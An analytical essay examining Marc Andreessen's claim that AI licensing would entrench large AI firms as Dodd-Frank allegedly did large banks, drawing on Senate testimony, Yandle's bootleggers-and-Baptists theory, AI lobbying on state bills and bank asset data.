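# Marc Andreessen's Dodd-Frank argument against AI licensing

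## What Andreessen argued

Marc Andreessen argues that regulating artificial intelligence (AI) will benefit the biggest AI companies, just as he says the Dodd-Frank Act benefited the biggest banks. Congress passed the act in response to the 2008 financial crisis, with the promise that it would rein in those banks. Andreessen makes the argument in one short section of a long essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023.

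As a student at the University of Illinois, Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the web browser that became the foundation of Netscape, according to the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. He later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young technology companies. Its AI investments include xAI, Mistral AI and Character.AI, according to TechCrunch (2024), so he has a financial interest in how governments treat AI start-ups, which his critics have emphasized. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reported that Andreessen said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington.

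### The crisis, the law and the vocabulary

In 2008 losses on American mortgages spread through a financial system whose largest firms all owed one another money. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that September, loans became hard to get, and Congress authorised $700 billion to steady the system. Officials rescued several giant firms because they feared that letting the firms collapse would do more harm than rescuing them. A bank is "too big to fail" when its collapse would do so much damage that everyone expects the government to step in. Lenders who count on a rescue charge the bank less interest.

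The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 rewrote American financial regulation in response to the 2008 financial crisis, and its preamble lists ending "too big to fail" among its purposes. It did not order any bank to break up, but it put the largest banks under closer supervision, required them to undergo regular stress tests and draw up plans for their own bankruptcy, and gave regulators a procedure for shutting down a large financial firm that was failing.

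Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules, or of their enforcement, to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. It can happen when firms lobby over the text of a law, or later, when an agency relies on the industry it oversees for information and staff. Under most product rules, a company can sell first and is held responsible for any harm afterwards. Under licensing, it needs permission first, which can be open to capture because whoever grants permission decides who enters the market. An AI licensing rule forbids developing or releasing certain AI models without prior government permission.

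### Who was asking for licences in 2023

On 16 May 2023, three weeks before the essay came out, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government might require licensing and testing for the development and release of AI models above a threshold of capabilities. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for specifics, Altman proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape into the wild.

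Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licensing scheme for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and not for what models could do at the time. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where a law should draw the line, Altman offered two answers. The easy one was an amount of computing power, which officials would adjust as algorithms improved. He preferred a list of abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create novel biological agents, though he thought this would be harder to write. Start-ups, open-source projects (which publish their models for anyone to use and modify) and individual researchers working below the line would face a different and lighter framework. "The regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google," he told Senator Peter Welch.

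The idea had support in both parties. The law firm Pillsbury listed Senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among those who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. Within ten days, two companies had published similar proposals. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman signed with two colleagues, called for an international authority to inspect and audit the most powerful projects. It also asked governments to exempt companies and open-source developers below a "significant capability threshold" from licences and audits. In *Governing AI*, Smith (2023), the president of OpenAI's backer Microsoft, proposed a new agency to license highly capable models. He went further than OpenAI by proposing that AI systems that run critical infrastructure operate only in licensed data centres. Reporting on Smith's remarks, GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize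 its risks?* pointed out that such rules could insulate established players from competition, and that Microsoft already had nearly 350 people working on AI governance.

People had raised concerns about regulatory capture before Andreessen wrote, and some of them favoured regulation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman and backed a new agency, warned the senators of an outcome where "we put so much burden that only the big players can do it". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that rules can help the big firms get bigger. Not every large company wanted the new agency. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, resisted the idea when Senator Graham asked her about it, and argued for regulating particular uses of AI through existing authorities.

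### The argument, premise by premise

Andreessen borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's distinction between "Baptists," who want a rule on moral grounds, and "bootleggers," who profit from it. He writes that in the AI debate, the Baptists sincerely believe AI threatens humanity, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out competitors. He uses the bank story as evidence of which group wins.

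1. After 2008, reformers demanded new laws to break up the "too big to fail" banks. (Historical.)
2. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and its backers presented it as the answer to that demand. (Historical.)
3. The big banks co-opted the law. (Causal: their influence explains what it became.)
4. As a result, the same banks are now "much, much larger". (Historical as to their size, causal as to the reason.)
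5. The drive for AI regulation is following the same course. (An analogy, which he asserts of events still under way in 2023.)
6. AI regulation will therefore yield a cartel of government-approved vendors, safe from start-ups and open-source competitors. (A prediction.)

Andreessen uses "cartel" to mean a group of firms that government rules shield from competition. In the textbook sense, a cartel is a group of firms that agree among themselves to restrain competition. He calls the AI cartel "the software version" of the too-big-to-fail banks.

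Andreessen does not state the prediction as directly as it appears in the list. He says that AI executives would profit if regulatory barriers created a cartel, that bootleggers tend to win, and that "this is what is happening" with AI, but he leaves the reader to connect these claims. He also wavers on how reliable the pattern is. In one sentence the bootleggers "win", and in the next they "often" get what they want. If the pattern has exceptions, an AI law could escape capture, but he does not say what an exception would look like.

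Andreessen's argument depends mostly on its causal premises, which the essay supports least. He cites no figures on bank size, names no bank, and identifies no provision of the Act that the banks wrote or shaped in their favor. Banks can grow for reasons unrelated to a statute, so their size after 2010 does not by itself show that they captured the law or that the law made them grow. He also does not explain how a rule would keep small AI companies out.

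No form of the word "license" appears in it either. Andreessen refers to "regulatory barriers" and "restrictions, regulations, and laws", which would cover disclosure duties or liability rules as easily as a permit system. It is fair to read him as an opponent of AI licensing, since OpenAI and Microsoft had proposed it a few weeks earlier, but this reading applies his broader argument to its most obvious target. The argument may well be stronger against licences than against the milder rules his wording also covers.

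Andreessen limits the argument in two ways. He says the bootleggers can exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right", so someone could accept his whole account of the banks and still think AI is dangerous. He also concedes that identifying the actors and impugning their motives is not enough, and that both sides' arguments deserve an answer on the merits. He spends most of the essay trying to give one. He dismisses the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity as a category error, but accepts one of the five risks he discusses, that AI will help bad people do bad things. To address it, he recommends relying on existing criminal law and using AI for defence.

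### His remedy

At the end of the essay, Andreessen proposes letting large AI companies build "as fast and aggressively as they can" without allowing them regulatory capture or a protected cartel. Start-ups would have the same freedom, and the government would neither protect their bigger rivals nor help the start-ups themselves. He wants no regulatory barriers "whatsoever" for open-source AI, arguing that free models keep the technology within reach of students and anyone who cannot pay for it. Governments would work with industry to defend against misuse and keep the West ahead of China.

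Andreessen's position is closer to Altman's testimony than the rhetoric suggests. Both men want small companies and open-source developers left largely alone. But Altman would require a licence from any developer whose model crossed a threshold, including a start-up or an open-source project, while Andreessen would require none. How much this difference matters depends largely on where the threshold sits and whether newcomers have to cross it to compete with the leaders.

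### Later versions

Andreessen supplied part of the missing mechanism a month later, on a podcast his firm sponsors. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," he said, as reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate A.I.* (Confino, 2023). He described the expense of compliance as the barrier, since an AI company would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people", former officials on the payroll and the patience to work through checklists. He also retold the Dodd-Frank story, saying that lawyers and lobbyists had done much to write the law. In Confino's paraphrase, the landscape of powerful banks stayed virtually unchanged, a weaker claim than the essay's "much, much larger". Andreessen thought the AI case was worse than the banking one because the lobbying targeted open-source software as well as start-ups. A spokesperson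 for the firm declined to say which big companies he meant.

By July 2024 the idea had become part of the firm's political programme. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) describe regulatory capture as "a wall of laws and regulations" that established firms put up against newcomers. They claim that it has produced government-enforced monopolies and cartels "in market after market". This claim is much broader than a lesson drawn from a single banking law, and it would need correspondingly broader evidence.

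Andreessen had predicted a cartel, and later in 2024 he said that the Biden administration was planning one. He said that officials had told him in meetings that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" (reprinted by MRC Free Speech America, 2026, a conservative advocacy site) and had told him outright not to fund AI start-ups. TechCrunch cautioned that it did not know whom he had met or how the others in the room would recall the conversation, and noted that the administration's public measures were milder than the ones he described.

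Altman denied knowing of any such plan. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration* reports him saying that he had been in a room with officials and other companies but had never heard them propose confining AI to a few obedient firms. His company stood to gain from such a plan, however, and he could speak only for meetings he attended. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes Andreessen's partner, Ben Horowitz, complaining that the White House thought it knew that start-ups would not matter and that only a few companies would be able to field big models. That is a forecast about cost, and Altman had made a similar one in 2023, when he told the Senate that he expected a relatively small number of companies to build the most advanced systems. The dispute may have a more ordinary explanation, since an official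 who shared this forecast could have sounded to a start-up investor as if they were announcing a policy. Without a record of the meetings, the question remains open, and the episode is weak evidence that AI rules were heading towards a cartel.

In May 2025 Altman and Smith returned to the Senate and urged a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called a notable shift for some of the industry's leaders. The shift does not reveal what they wanted in 2023, but it fits poorly with the claim that the largest AI companies have consistently driven regulation.

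In 2026 the argument has circulated mostly in its older forms. In January a16z reissued a June 2023 podcast in which Andreessen defends the essay and argues for open markets over regulation. His account of the Biden meetings resurfaced soon afterwards, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, during a dispute over military use of that technology. MRC Free Speech America presented the dispute as a reason to revisit Andreessen's warning. The dispute fits that warning poorly, because Andreessen had said the government would shelter the leading AI companies, and it was cutting off one of them.

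## Who shapes the rules: Baptists and bootleggers

In his essay, Andreessen credits the terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers" to unnamed economists and illustrates them with Prohibition. Yandle, who coined them, had a narrower law in mind. He introduced the theory in 1983 in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a short article he wrote as executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. In the 1970s his job had been to review proposed federal rules, and he had assumed that regulators chose expensive methods because nobody had taught them economics. He found that many of them knew quite a lot about it. He was more surprised that some companies facing the costly rules were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of those rules.

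Yandle's example is a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competition for one day a week. Regulators are content too, since a simple, uniform rule is easy to enforce and leaves little room for mistakes. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle describes what each group contributes. The Baptists make the moral case in public, which gives politicians a respectable reason to act. The bootleggers work out of public view and "grease the political machinery" with part of the profit they expect. They can also rely on the Baptists to monitor enforcement.

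A bootlegger cares more about the wording of a rule than about its aim. He wants a ban on Sunday sales but would never support a ban on Sunday drinking, because he would lose his customers. Yandle's best illustration is a 1977 clean-air law that required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Even plants burning low-sulphur coal from the western states needed scrubbers, so western coal lost much of its advantage. Producers of dirtier eastern coal celebrated the law, along with most environmental groups. Yandle tells readers to look for details such as a prescribed technology, stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, or a clause exempting existing businesses.

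### Where Andreessen departs from the theory

Yandle's bootlegger profits from the restriction itself. Andreessen also counts anyone who receives a salary or grant "to foster AI panic", and he lists universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets among those who pay them. But a university researcher gains nothing when a licensing rule keeps a start-up out of the market. She may have a reason to exaggerate, because alarm can attract funding, but that bias is different from the bootlegger's and would apply equally to the people a16z pays to argue against regulation.

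Yandle did allow that bootleggers could pose as Baptists. In 1999 he described corn growers who defended their ethanol subsidy by talking about global warming, and he called such people bootleggers "in Baptist costumes". Those growers, however, stood to collect the subsidy. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* makes a charge closer to his model, alleging that consumer-safety groups take money from "legacy corporations that benefit from stifling competition". If so, the corporations would be the bootleggers and the groups their Baptists.

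Andreessen also says that the bootleggers win and leave the Baptists wondering what went wrong. In Yandle's story both sides gain because the bars close on Sunday, although his 1983 article ends by remarking that after perhaps a century of agitation the saloon is still with us, "usually on Sundays, too". Yandle presents his theory as a footnote to the work of the economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman, and he takes from Peltzman the point that no interest group gets its way completely. Regulators have to balance the demands on them, so they serve at least part of the public interest.

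The theory explains how some rules pass and survive, but not how often bootleggers succeed. Yandle's examples cannot be used to estimate that rate because he chose them for fitting the theory. He remarks that once people learn the theory, they seem to find bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. This may be because the theory explains many laws, or only because it is easy to fit to a law after the fact.

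### The banks and the Dodd-Frank Act

The big banks mostly fought the Dodd-Frank Act, though if they were the bootleggers of 2010, they should have wanted it, or at least some of its clauses. The American Bankers Association opposed the new consumer protection bureau. The largest banks lobbied against the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' speculation with their own money, and against a plan to make them move their derivatives trading into separate companies. But SIFMA, the main trade group for Wall Street firms, supported a regulator for system-wide risk and a procedure for winding down giant firms that fail. Large banks also wanted federal law to keep overriding many state consumer rules.

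On 6 May 2010, the Senate voted 61 to 33 against a proposal by reformers to break up the biggest banks. The amendment, from Senators Sherrod Brown and Ted Kaufman, would have forced those banks to shrink by limiting any one bank to 10 per cent of the nation's insured deposits and its other liabilities to 2 per cent of gross domestic product. More than two dozen Democrats voted against it.

Both the banks and the Obama administration opposed the amendment. A senior Treasury official told John Heilemann of *New York* magazine that it would probably have passed with the administration's support. Andreessen is right that the Act did not break up the banks. But senators voted down the break-up in public, more than two months before the Act became law. That doesn't fit well with a story in which Congress adopted the reformers' remedy and the banks then took it over.

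The banks did better on the details. To win Senator Scott Brown's vote, the bill's negotiators let banks keep up to 3 per cent of their core capital in hedge funds and private equity funds. Congress then left federal agencies to write nearly 400 rules, a process that few people outside the industry had the time or money to follow. In *Don't 'Screw Joe the Plummer'* (2013), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec studied the agencies' records of meetings about the Volcker Rule and found that financial firms, their trade groups and their lawyers accounted for roughly three-quarters of the meetings.

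In 2013 *The New York Times* reported that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to loosen the derivatives provision. Congress enacted the change in December 2014. The banks also lost some of these fights. JPMorgan Chase had lobbied for the Volcker Rule to let it hedge its whole portfolio at once. After its London office lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades the bank had described as hedges, regulators tightened the final rule.

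When Andreessen says the banks "coopted" the Act, he could mean that they wrote it, weakened it, or later profited from it. There is strong evidence that they weakened it and little evidence that they wrote it. He told the podcast that lawyers and lobbyists had done much of the drafting, but in the best-known case of a bank supplying text, Citigroup's language went into a partial repeal of the Act.

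A firm can benefit from a rule it fought if the rule hurts its smaller rivals more. Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, told investors in 2015 that barriers to entering his business were at a modern high, partly because of regulation.

The distinction matters for AI because each claim implies a different remedy. If established firms write the rules, legislators should distrust the rules those firms propose. If the firms mainly weaken rules after the public has stopped watching, legislators may need a tighter law that leaves less to negotiate later, which is the opposite of what Andreessen recommends.

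### What the AI companies did after 2023

OpenAI's request for licences in 2023 looked like a good example of Yandle's theory, but the company was supporting an idea rather than a specific bill. State legislators soon wrote bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and would have exposed them to lawsuits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, then signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating softer terms.

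| Company | Position in 2023 | Position on the state bills |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked for an agency to license the most capable models | Opposed SB 1047; asked Newsom in 2025 to accept federal or European commitments in place of state rules; spoke in favour of the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it |
| Anthropic | Chief executive Dario Amodei urged the Senate to require testing and auditing of powerful new models | Sought amendments to SB 1047, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs; endorsed SB 53; supported the RAISE Act |
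| Google | Preferred existing regulators to a new AI agency | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Meta | Published its models openly; its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused rivals of seeking regulatory capture | Opposed SB 1047; set up its own political committees in 2025 |
| a16z | Opposed regulatory barriers | Campaigned against SB 1047 and against state regulation of AI development |

Most of the large companies opposed SB 1047, the first demanding bill they faced, although bootleggers are supposed to support regulation. A defender of Andreessen could answer that bootleggers support only rules whose details benefit them, and that SB 1047 threatened the leading companies with liability while doing little to keep anyone else out. That is a fair use of Yandle's theory, but if supporting a rule and opposing it both count as bootlegging, the companies' behaviour can no longer show whether Andreessen was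 right.

His own firm's alliances have changed too. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, reported that Casado, an a16z partner and one of the most forceful opponents of SB 1047, said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate. Eight months later the firm was helping to lead a much larger campaign through Leading the Future, a political committee that planned to spend $100 million opposing tougher AI laws and the lawmakers behind them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*). Andreessen had warned of a cartel of big AI companies, but his firm was now funding a campaign alongside its other prominent backer, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which had asked for licences.

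The committee raised $125 million in 2025, and some of the money went to online influencers, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Its targets included Alex Bores, a RAISE Act sponsor running for Congress. Anthropic put $20 million into a rival group, Public First Action, which spent more than $3 million supporting Bores. The $3 million figure comes from a former a16z partner's June 2026 piece in The New York Times, *I was a V.C. Partner. We Can’t Let Silicon Valley Buy Democracy*, which objected to the spending on both sides.

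Of the large labs, Anthropic is the easiest to cast as a bootlegger, because it kept supporting state bills. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers.

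The exemption is a good answer to the charge that SB 53 shuts out small firms, but it does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which compete with the closed models Anthropic sells. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting open-weight models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reported that OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence had become news, and that Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic says it opposes a ban, but Masnick argues that the limits it wants would remove what makes such models good. Declining to sign a letter is weak evidence of a plan to suppress competitors. A lab that lobbied for restrictions on open models would fit Andreessen's description much better.

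### The slowdown lawsuit

In September 2026 a cartel allegation reached court, though in a different form from Andreessen's. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press also reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss safety (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

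The plaintiffs are describing a textbook cartel, without the government protection that Andreessen predicted. If four companies agreed to slow down without that protection, a fifth could overtake them. Under a waiver, the government would only permit companies to talk to each other and would not stop anyone from building a model.

Even so, Amodei was asking for relief from competition law on grounds of public safety, a kind of request that Yandle's theory gives reason to examine closely. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

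### Arguing from motive

Many of Andreessen's critics have responded to his attack on other people's motives by questioning his own. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated Andreessen's entire essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave for his claim that some people are "paid to attack AI". It led to Stanford researchers who had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern. Jacobs also points out that Andreessen gets richer the more AI succeeds. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023), complained that Andreessen questioned the motives of people worried about AI without addressing their main worry, that AI systems might pursue goals their makers never intended.

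Others treat a16z as the self-interested party. The firm spent $6.24 million on lobbying about AI, digital assets and other issues from 2023 to 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Marc Andreessen*. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda Is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* traces such efforts to influence politicians to the 1990s, when venture capitalists used donations to nudge them into favouring their investments over established rivals.

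Mike Masnick made the harshest version of this case in Techdirt in June 2026. He accuses Andreessen and Horowitz of wanting to write the rules for their own benefit, though he does not use the word "bootlegger". His evidence includes a 2024 podcast on which the two men complained that President Biden would not meet them and described a three-hour dinner with Donald Trump. By the time Masnick wrote, the Trump administration had made Anthropic withdraw two models and had limited the release of one of OpenAI's. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling this worse than anything Biden had proposed. Masnick could find no public sign that Andreessen or Horowitz regretted backing Trump.

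Their silence is suggestive, but they may have other reasons for it, such as wanting to keep what influence they have. Masnick's account of what investors want relies on Jason Calacanis, another investor, who was explaining how people in his industry think and said he was not giving his own view. a16z also doesn't fit Yandle's definition of a bootlegger very well, because a bootlegger wants a restriction that hurts his competitors and a16z has mostly asked for fewer restrictions. It has an obvious financial interest in the outcome, but so does nearly everyone who lobbies.

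Hardly any of these critics discuss the banks. Jacobs wrote notes on most of the essay but none on the Dodd-Frank paragraph, Masnick did not mention it, and Patel was writing about a different problem. Confino, a reporter, did discuss the comparison. He accepted that the same big banks still dominated Wall Street and that many experts broadly agreed with Andreessen. He also noted that the bank failures of 2023 had exposed weaknesses in regional banks, which are much smaller than the ones considered too big to fail.

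Knowing who profits from a rule helps readers decide which clauses to read first, but it does not show that the rule is bad. The scrubber requirement was wasteful because it made plants that burned cleaner coal buy expensive equipment anyway, and it would have been just as wasteful if no coal company had lobbied for it. Smoke alarm makers profit from a law requiring alarms, but the law may still save lives. Likewise, a16z's investments do not make its prediction about licensing wrong.

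Yandle recommends looking in the text of a rule for signs such as a standard that burdens newcomers more than established firms, or a required method that established firms already use. A reader can check an AI bill for these signs without knowing what its supporters privately want.

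## Did Dodd-Frank entrench the largest banks?

JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo, the four largest American banks, held about $7.6 trillion in assets at the end of 2010, five months after the Dodd-Frank Act became law. By the end of 2022, a few months before Andreessen called the big banks "much, much larger", their assets had grown by 46 per cent to $11 trillion. Consumer prices rose by about 35 per cent over the same twelve years, so their assets grew by about 8 per cent after inflation.

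The table gives each firm's total assets in trillions of dollars. The figures come from annual reports and, for 2025, from Wikipedia's *List of largest banks in the United States*. The last two rows compare the firms' combined assets with gross domestic product (GDP) and with the assets of all banks insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

| | End 2008 | End 2010 | End 2022 | End 2025 |
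|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Bank of America | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Citigroup | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Wells Fargo | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| All four (rounded separately) | 7.2 | 7.6 | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Relative to US GDP | 49% | 50% | 42% | 41% |
| Relative to all insured banks' assets | 52% | 57% | 47% | 50% |

So the four are smaller relative to the economy and the rest of the industry than they were when the Act passed. The exception is JPMorgan Chase, which has doubled in dollar terms and roughly kept pace with GDP, while Bank of America has fallen from 15 per cent of GDP to 11.

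The last row overstates the four firms' share because their totals include securities dealers and other businesses that are not insured banks. Their main banking subsidiaries alone held $10 trillion in assets at the end of 2025, according to the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator. That was 40 per cent of the $25.3 trillion the FDIC reported for all insured institutions. By June 2026 the four subsidiaries held $10.6 trillion, according to EconoMonitor's *US banks by total assets, Q2 2026* (2026).

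More than half of the growth between 2010 and 2022 came after 2019, when pandemic relief payments and the Federal Reserve's bond purchases raised bank deposits. That part is hard to attribute to a law passed in 2010.

### The mergers of 2008

"Much, much larger" is more accurate if growth is measured from before the crisis. Wells Fargo had $575 billion in assets at the start of 2008 and more than three times as much by 2022. But most of that growth came from buying Wachovia, a failing bank larger than itself, in October 2008.

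The other purchases followed the same pattern. According to the Federal Reserve, JPMorgan Chase bought the investment bank Bear Stearns with government assistance in March 2008. It took over Washington Mutual that September. Baily, Bekker and Holmes (2015) calculate in *The big four banks* that the two deals supplied at most $550 billion of the $613 billion that JPMorgan Chase added that year. Bank of America bought the mortgage lender Countrywide and then Merrill Lynch, which had $668 billion in assets. The Merrill deal closed on the first day of 2009, so it first appears in the table's 2010 column.

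The four firms' combined assets rose from $6.2 trillion in June 2008 to $7.4 trillion in June 2009, based on figures in American Banker's *Bank Holding Companies with the Most Assets* (2009). The total rose even though Citigroup, which made no large purchase, shrank by 12 per cent. Officials had encouraged these mergers, so Andreessen could fairly blame the government for part of the banks' size, but not the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress had not yet written.

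The four largest banks were growing quickly before Dodd-Frank. Their share of American bank assets rose from 27 per cent in late 2002 to nearly half by mid-2009, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Economic Snapshot for September 9, 2009* (2009). Baily and his co-authors attribute the earlier growth largely to deregulation. A 1994 law, the Riegle-Neal Act, let banks open branches across state lines, and a 1999 law let them combine with securities firms and insurers. By their figures, the four banks' assets grew by 14.8 per cent a year from 2003 to 2008 and by 1.8 per cent a year from 2009 to 2014. The four banks' share of the industry fell from 52.5 per cent in 2008 to 51.2 per cent in 2014.

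The Act may still have helped the largest banks, which might have lost more ground without it. But anyone who claims that it helped them needs to explain how a law that put its heaviest duties on the largest banks could have hurt their smaller rivals more.

### Why a rule can weigh most on small firms

The usual argument that Dodd-Frank entrenched the largest banks is based on fixed costs. Some compliance costs do not depend on a firm's size, such as a lawyer to read the rule, software to produce the reports and an officer to sign them. If these costs are F dollars a year and the firm's revenue is R, they are a share F/R of revenue, which shrinks as the firm grows.

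Suppose F is $500,000. A community bank with $10 million in revenue loses 5 per cent of it to the rule. If the bank normally keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit, the rule cuts that profit by a quarter. A bank with $100 billion in revenue loses only 0.0005 per cent. The rule can affect entry even more. Founders who expected a new bank to earn $400,000 a year would now expect it to lose $100,000, and they would not open it.

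Lawmakers can reverse this result by exempting the community bank, which reduces its F to zero. If they also impose duties that cost the giant 1 per cent of its revenue, the giant pays $1 billion and the community bank pays nothing. The Dodd-Frank Act contains fixed costs, exemptions and extra burdens on large banks, so the formula alone cannot show whom the Act favoured.

Rules that hurt small banks do not necessarily help the four largest. A community bank that cannot afford to comply may sell itself to another community bank nearby.

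### What happened to community banks

Small banks were disappearing long before Dodd-Frank passed in 2010. Wheelock (2011) reports in *Banking Industry Consolidation and Market Structure* that the number of commercial banks fell from 14,495 in 1984 to 6,532 in 2010. The ten largest banks' share of deposits rose from 15 per cent in 1993 to 49 per cent in 2010. Wheelock also found that the average local market had not become much more concentrated, because many mergers joined banks from different places. Any study of the Act has to separate its effect from this older trend.

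The best-known evidence against the Act is *The State and Fate of Community Banking* (Lux and Greene, 2015), a Harvard working paper that tracks market shares in FDIC data. Community banks, defined as those with less than $10 billion in assets, lost 6 per cent of their share of industry assets between mid-2006 and mid-2010, then more than 12 per cent over roughly the next four years. Banks with $1 billion or less lost 19 per cent. Lux and Greene conclude that complex, badly coordinated regulation was speeding up consolidation "for the wrong reasons".

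Their comparison depends on its starting period, the crisis, when large banks were in serious trouble and small ones held up comparatively well. In their own longer series, the community banks' share fell from over 40 per cent in 1994 to around 20 per cent two decades later, or about 3.5 per cent a year. The 12 per cent loss in the four years after the Act is a little over 3 per cent a year, which is faster than during the crisis but about the same as the long-run average. A before-and-after comparison of this kind cannot show what small banks would have lost without the law.

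The White House Council of Economic Advisers reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Performance of Community Banks Over Time* (2016). It found that large banks' share of all loans rose from about 50 per cent in 1994 to about 80 per cent in 2015, but that the vast majority of the change came before 2008. Community banks' share had held steady at about 20 per cent since then. The two papers differ partly because Lux and Greene's headline figure counts assets, while the Council's counts loans. The Council also adjusts its size limits for inflation, so a bank does not stop counting as a community bank merely because prices have risen.

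The Council was defending a law that its own president had signed, and the industry objected at once. The American Bankers Association's president replied that 1,708 community banks had disappeared since July 2010, according to the ABA Banking Journal. That number is weaker evidence against the law than it appears, because 65 per cent of the mergers that absorbed community banks in 2014 joined them to other community banks, up from almost 40 per cent in 1994. Camden Fine, who led the community banks' own trade group, blamed decades of accumulated rules and not the Dodd-Frank Act alone, as reported in American Banker's *Dodd-Frank Is Not Killing Community Banks*.

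The losses were also concentrated among very small banks. In *The community banks*, Baily and Montalbano (2015) found that the number of banking organisations with less than $100 million in assets fell from 3,255 in 2003 to 1,919 in 2014, while the number with more than $300 million rose. Some of the smallest had grown past $100 million. A fixed cost of compliance would produce this pattern, but so would the price of computer systems. Baily and Montalbano also note that the smallest banks make up too little of the industry for their decline to have affected the wider economy much.

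### Small loans and capital requirements

*The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Small Business* (Bordo and Duca, 2018) offers stronger evidence for the fixed-cost mechanism. A small loan requires much of the same paperwork as a large one, so a new fixed cost per loan should push banks towards larger loans. Bordo and Duca found that business loans of less than $1 million had fallen as a share of all business lending since 2010, by 9 percentage points at banks with at least $300 million in assets and by twice as much at smaller banks. After they controlled for the business cycle and bank size, the change in regulation accounted for almost all of the fall in their model.

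They supported this with a Federal Reserve survey in which loan officers reported tightening standards more for small firms than for larger ones. The timing also fits. According to NBER's summary of the paper, *Small Business Lending Declined after Dodd-Frank Passed*, the gap between small and large loans stopped widening, but did not close, after regulators eased some rules for smaller banks in 2015.

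The Act reached every bank at about the same time, so the paper has no unaffected group to compare them with. A statistical term for "after 2010" also captures the effects of anything else that changed around then, such as the growth of online lenders. The paper counts any bank with $300 million in assets as larger, so most of its larger banks are community banks by the usual definition. The results are good evidence that the rules made small loans less attractive, but they provide little evidence about whether JPMorgan Chase gained.

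The economists Dean Corbae and Pablo D'Erasmo studied the largest banks using a model in which, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, where D'Erasmo works, a few big banks with market power compete against many small ones. They raised the model's capital requirement, the minimum share of its risk-weighted assets that a bank must fund with its owners' money, from 4 to 8.5 per cent. Fewer banks failed, fewer opened, and the industry became more concentrated. The big banks cut dividends, kept more of their earnings and used the money to take a larger share of lending. Total lending fell by 9 per cent in the long run.

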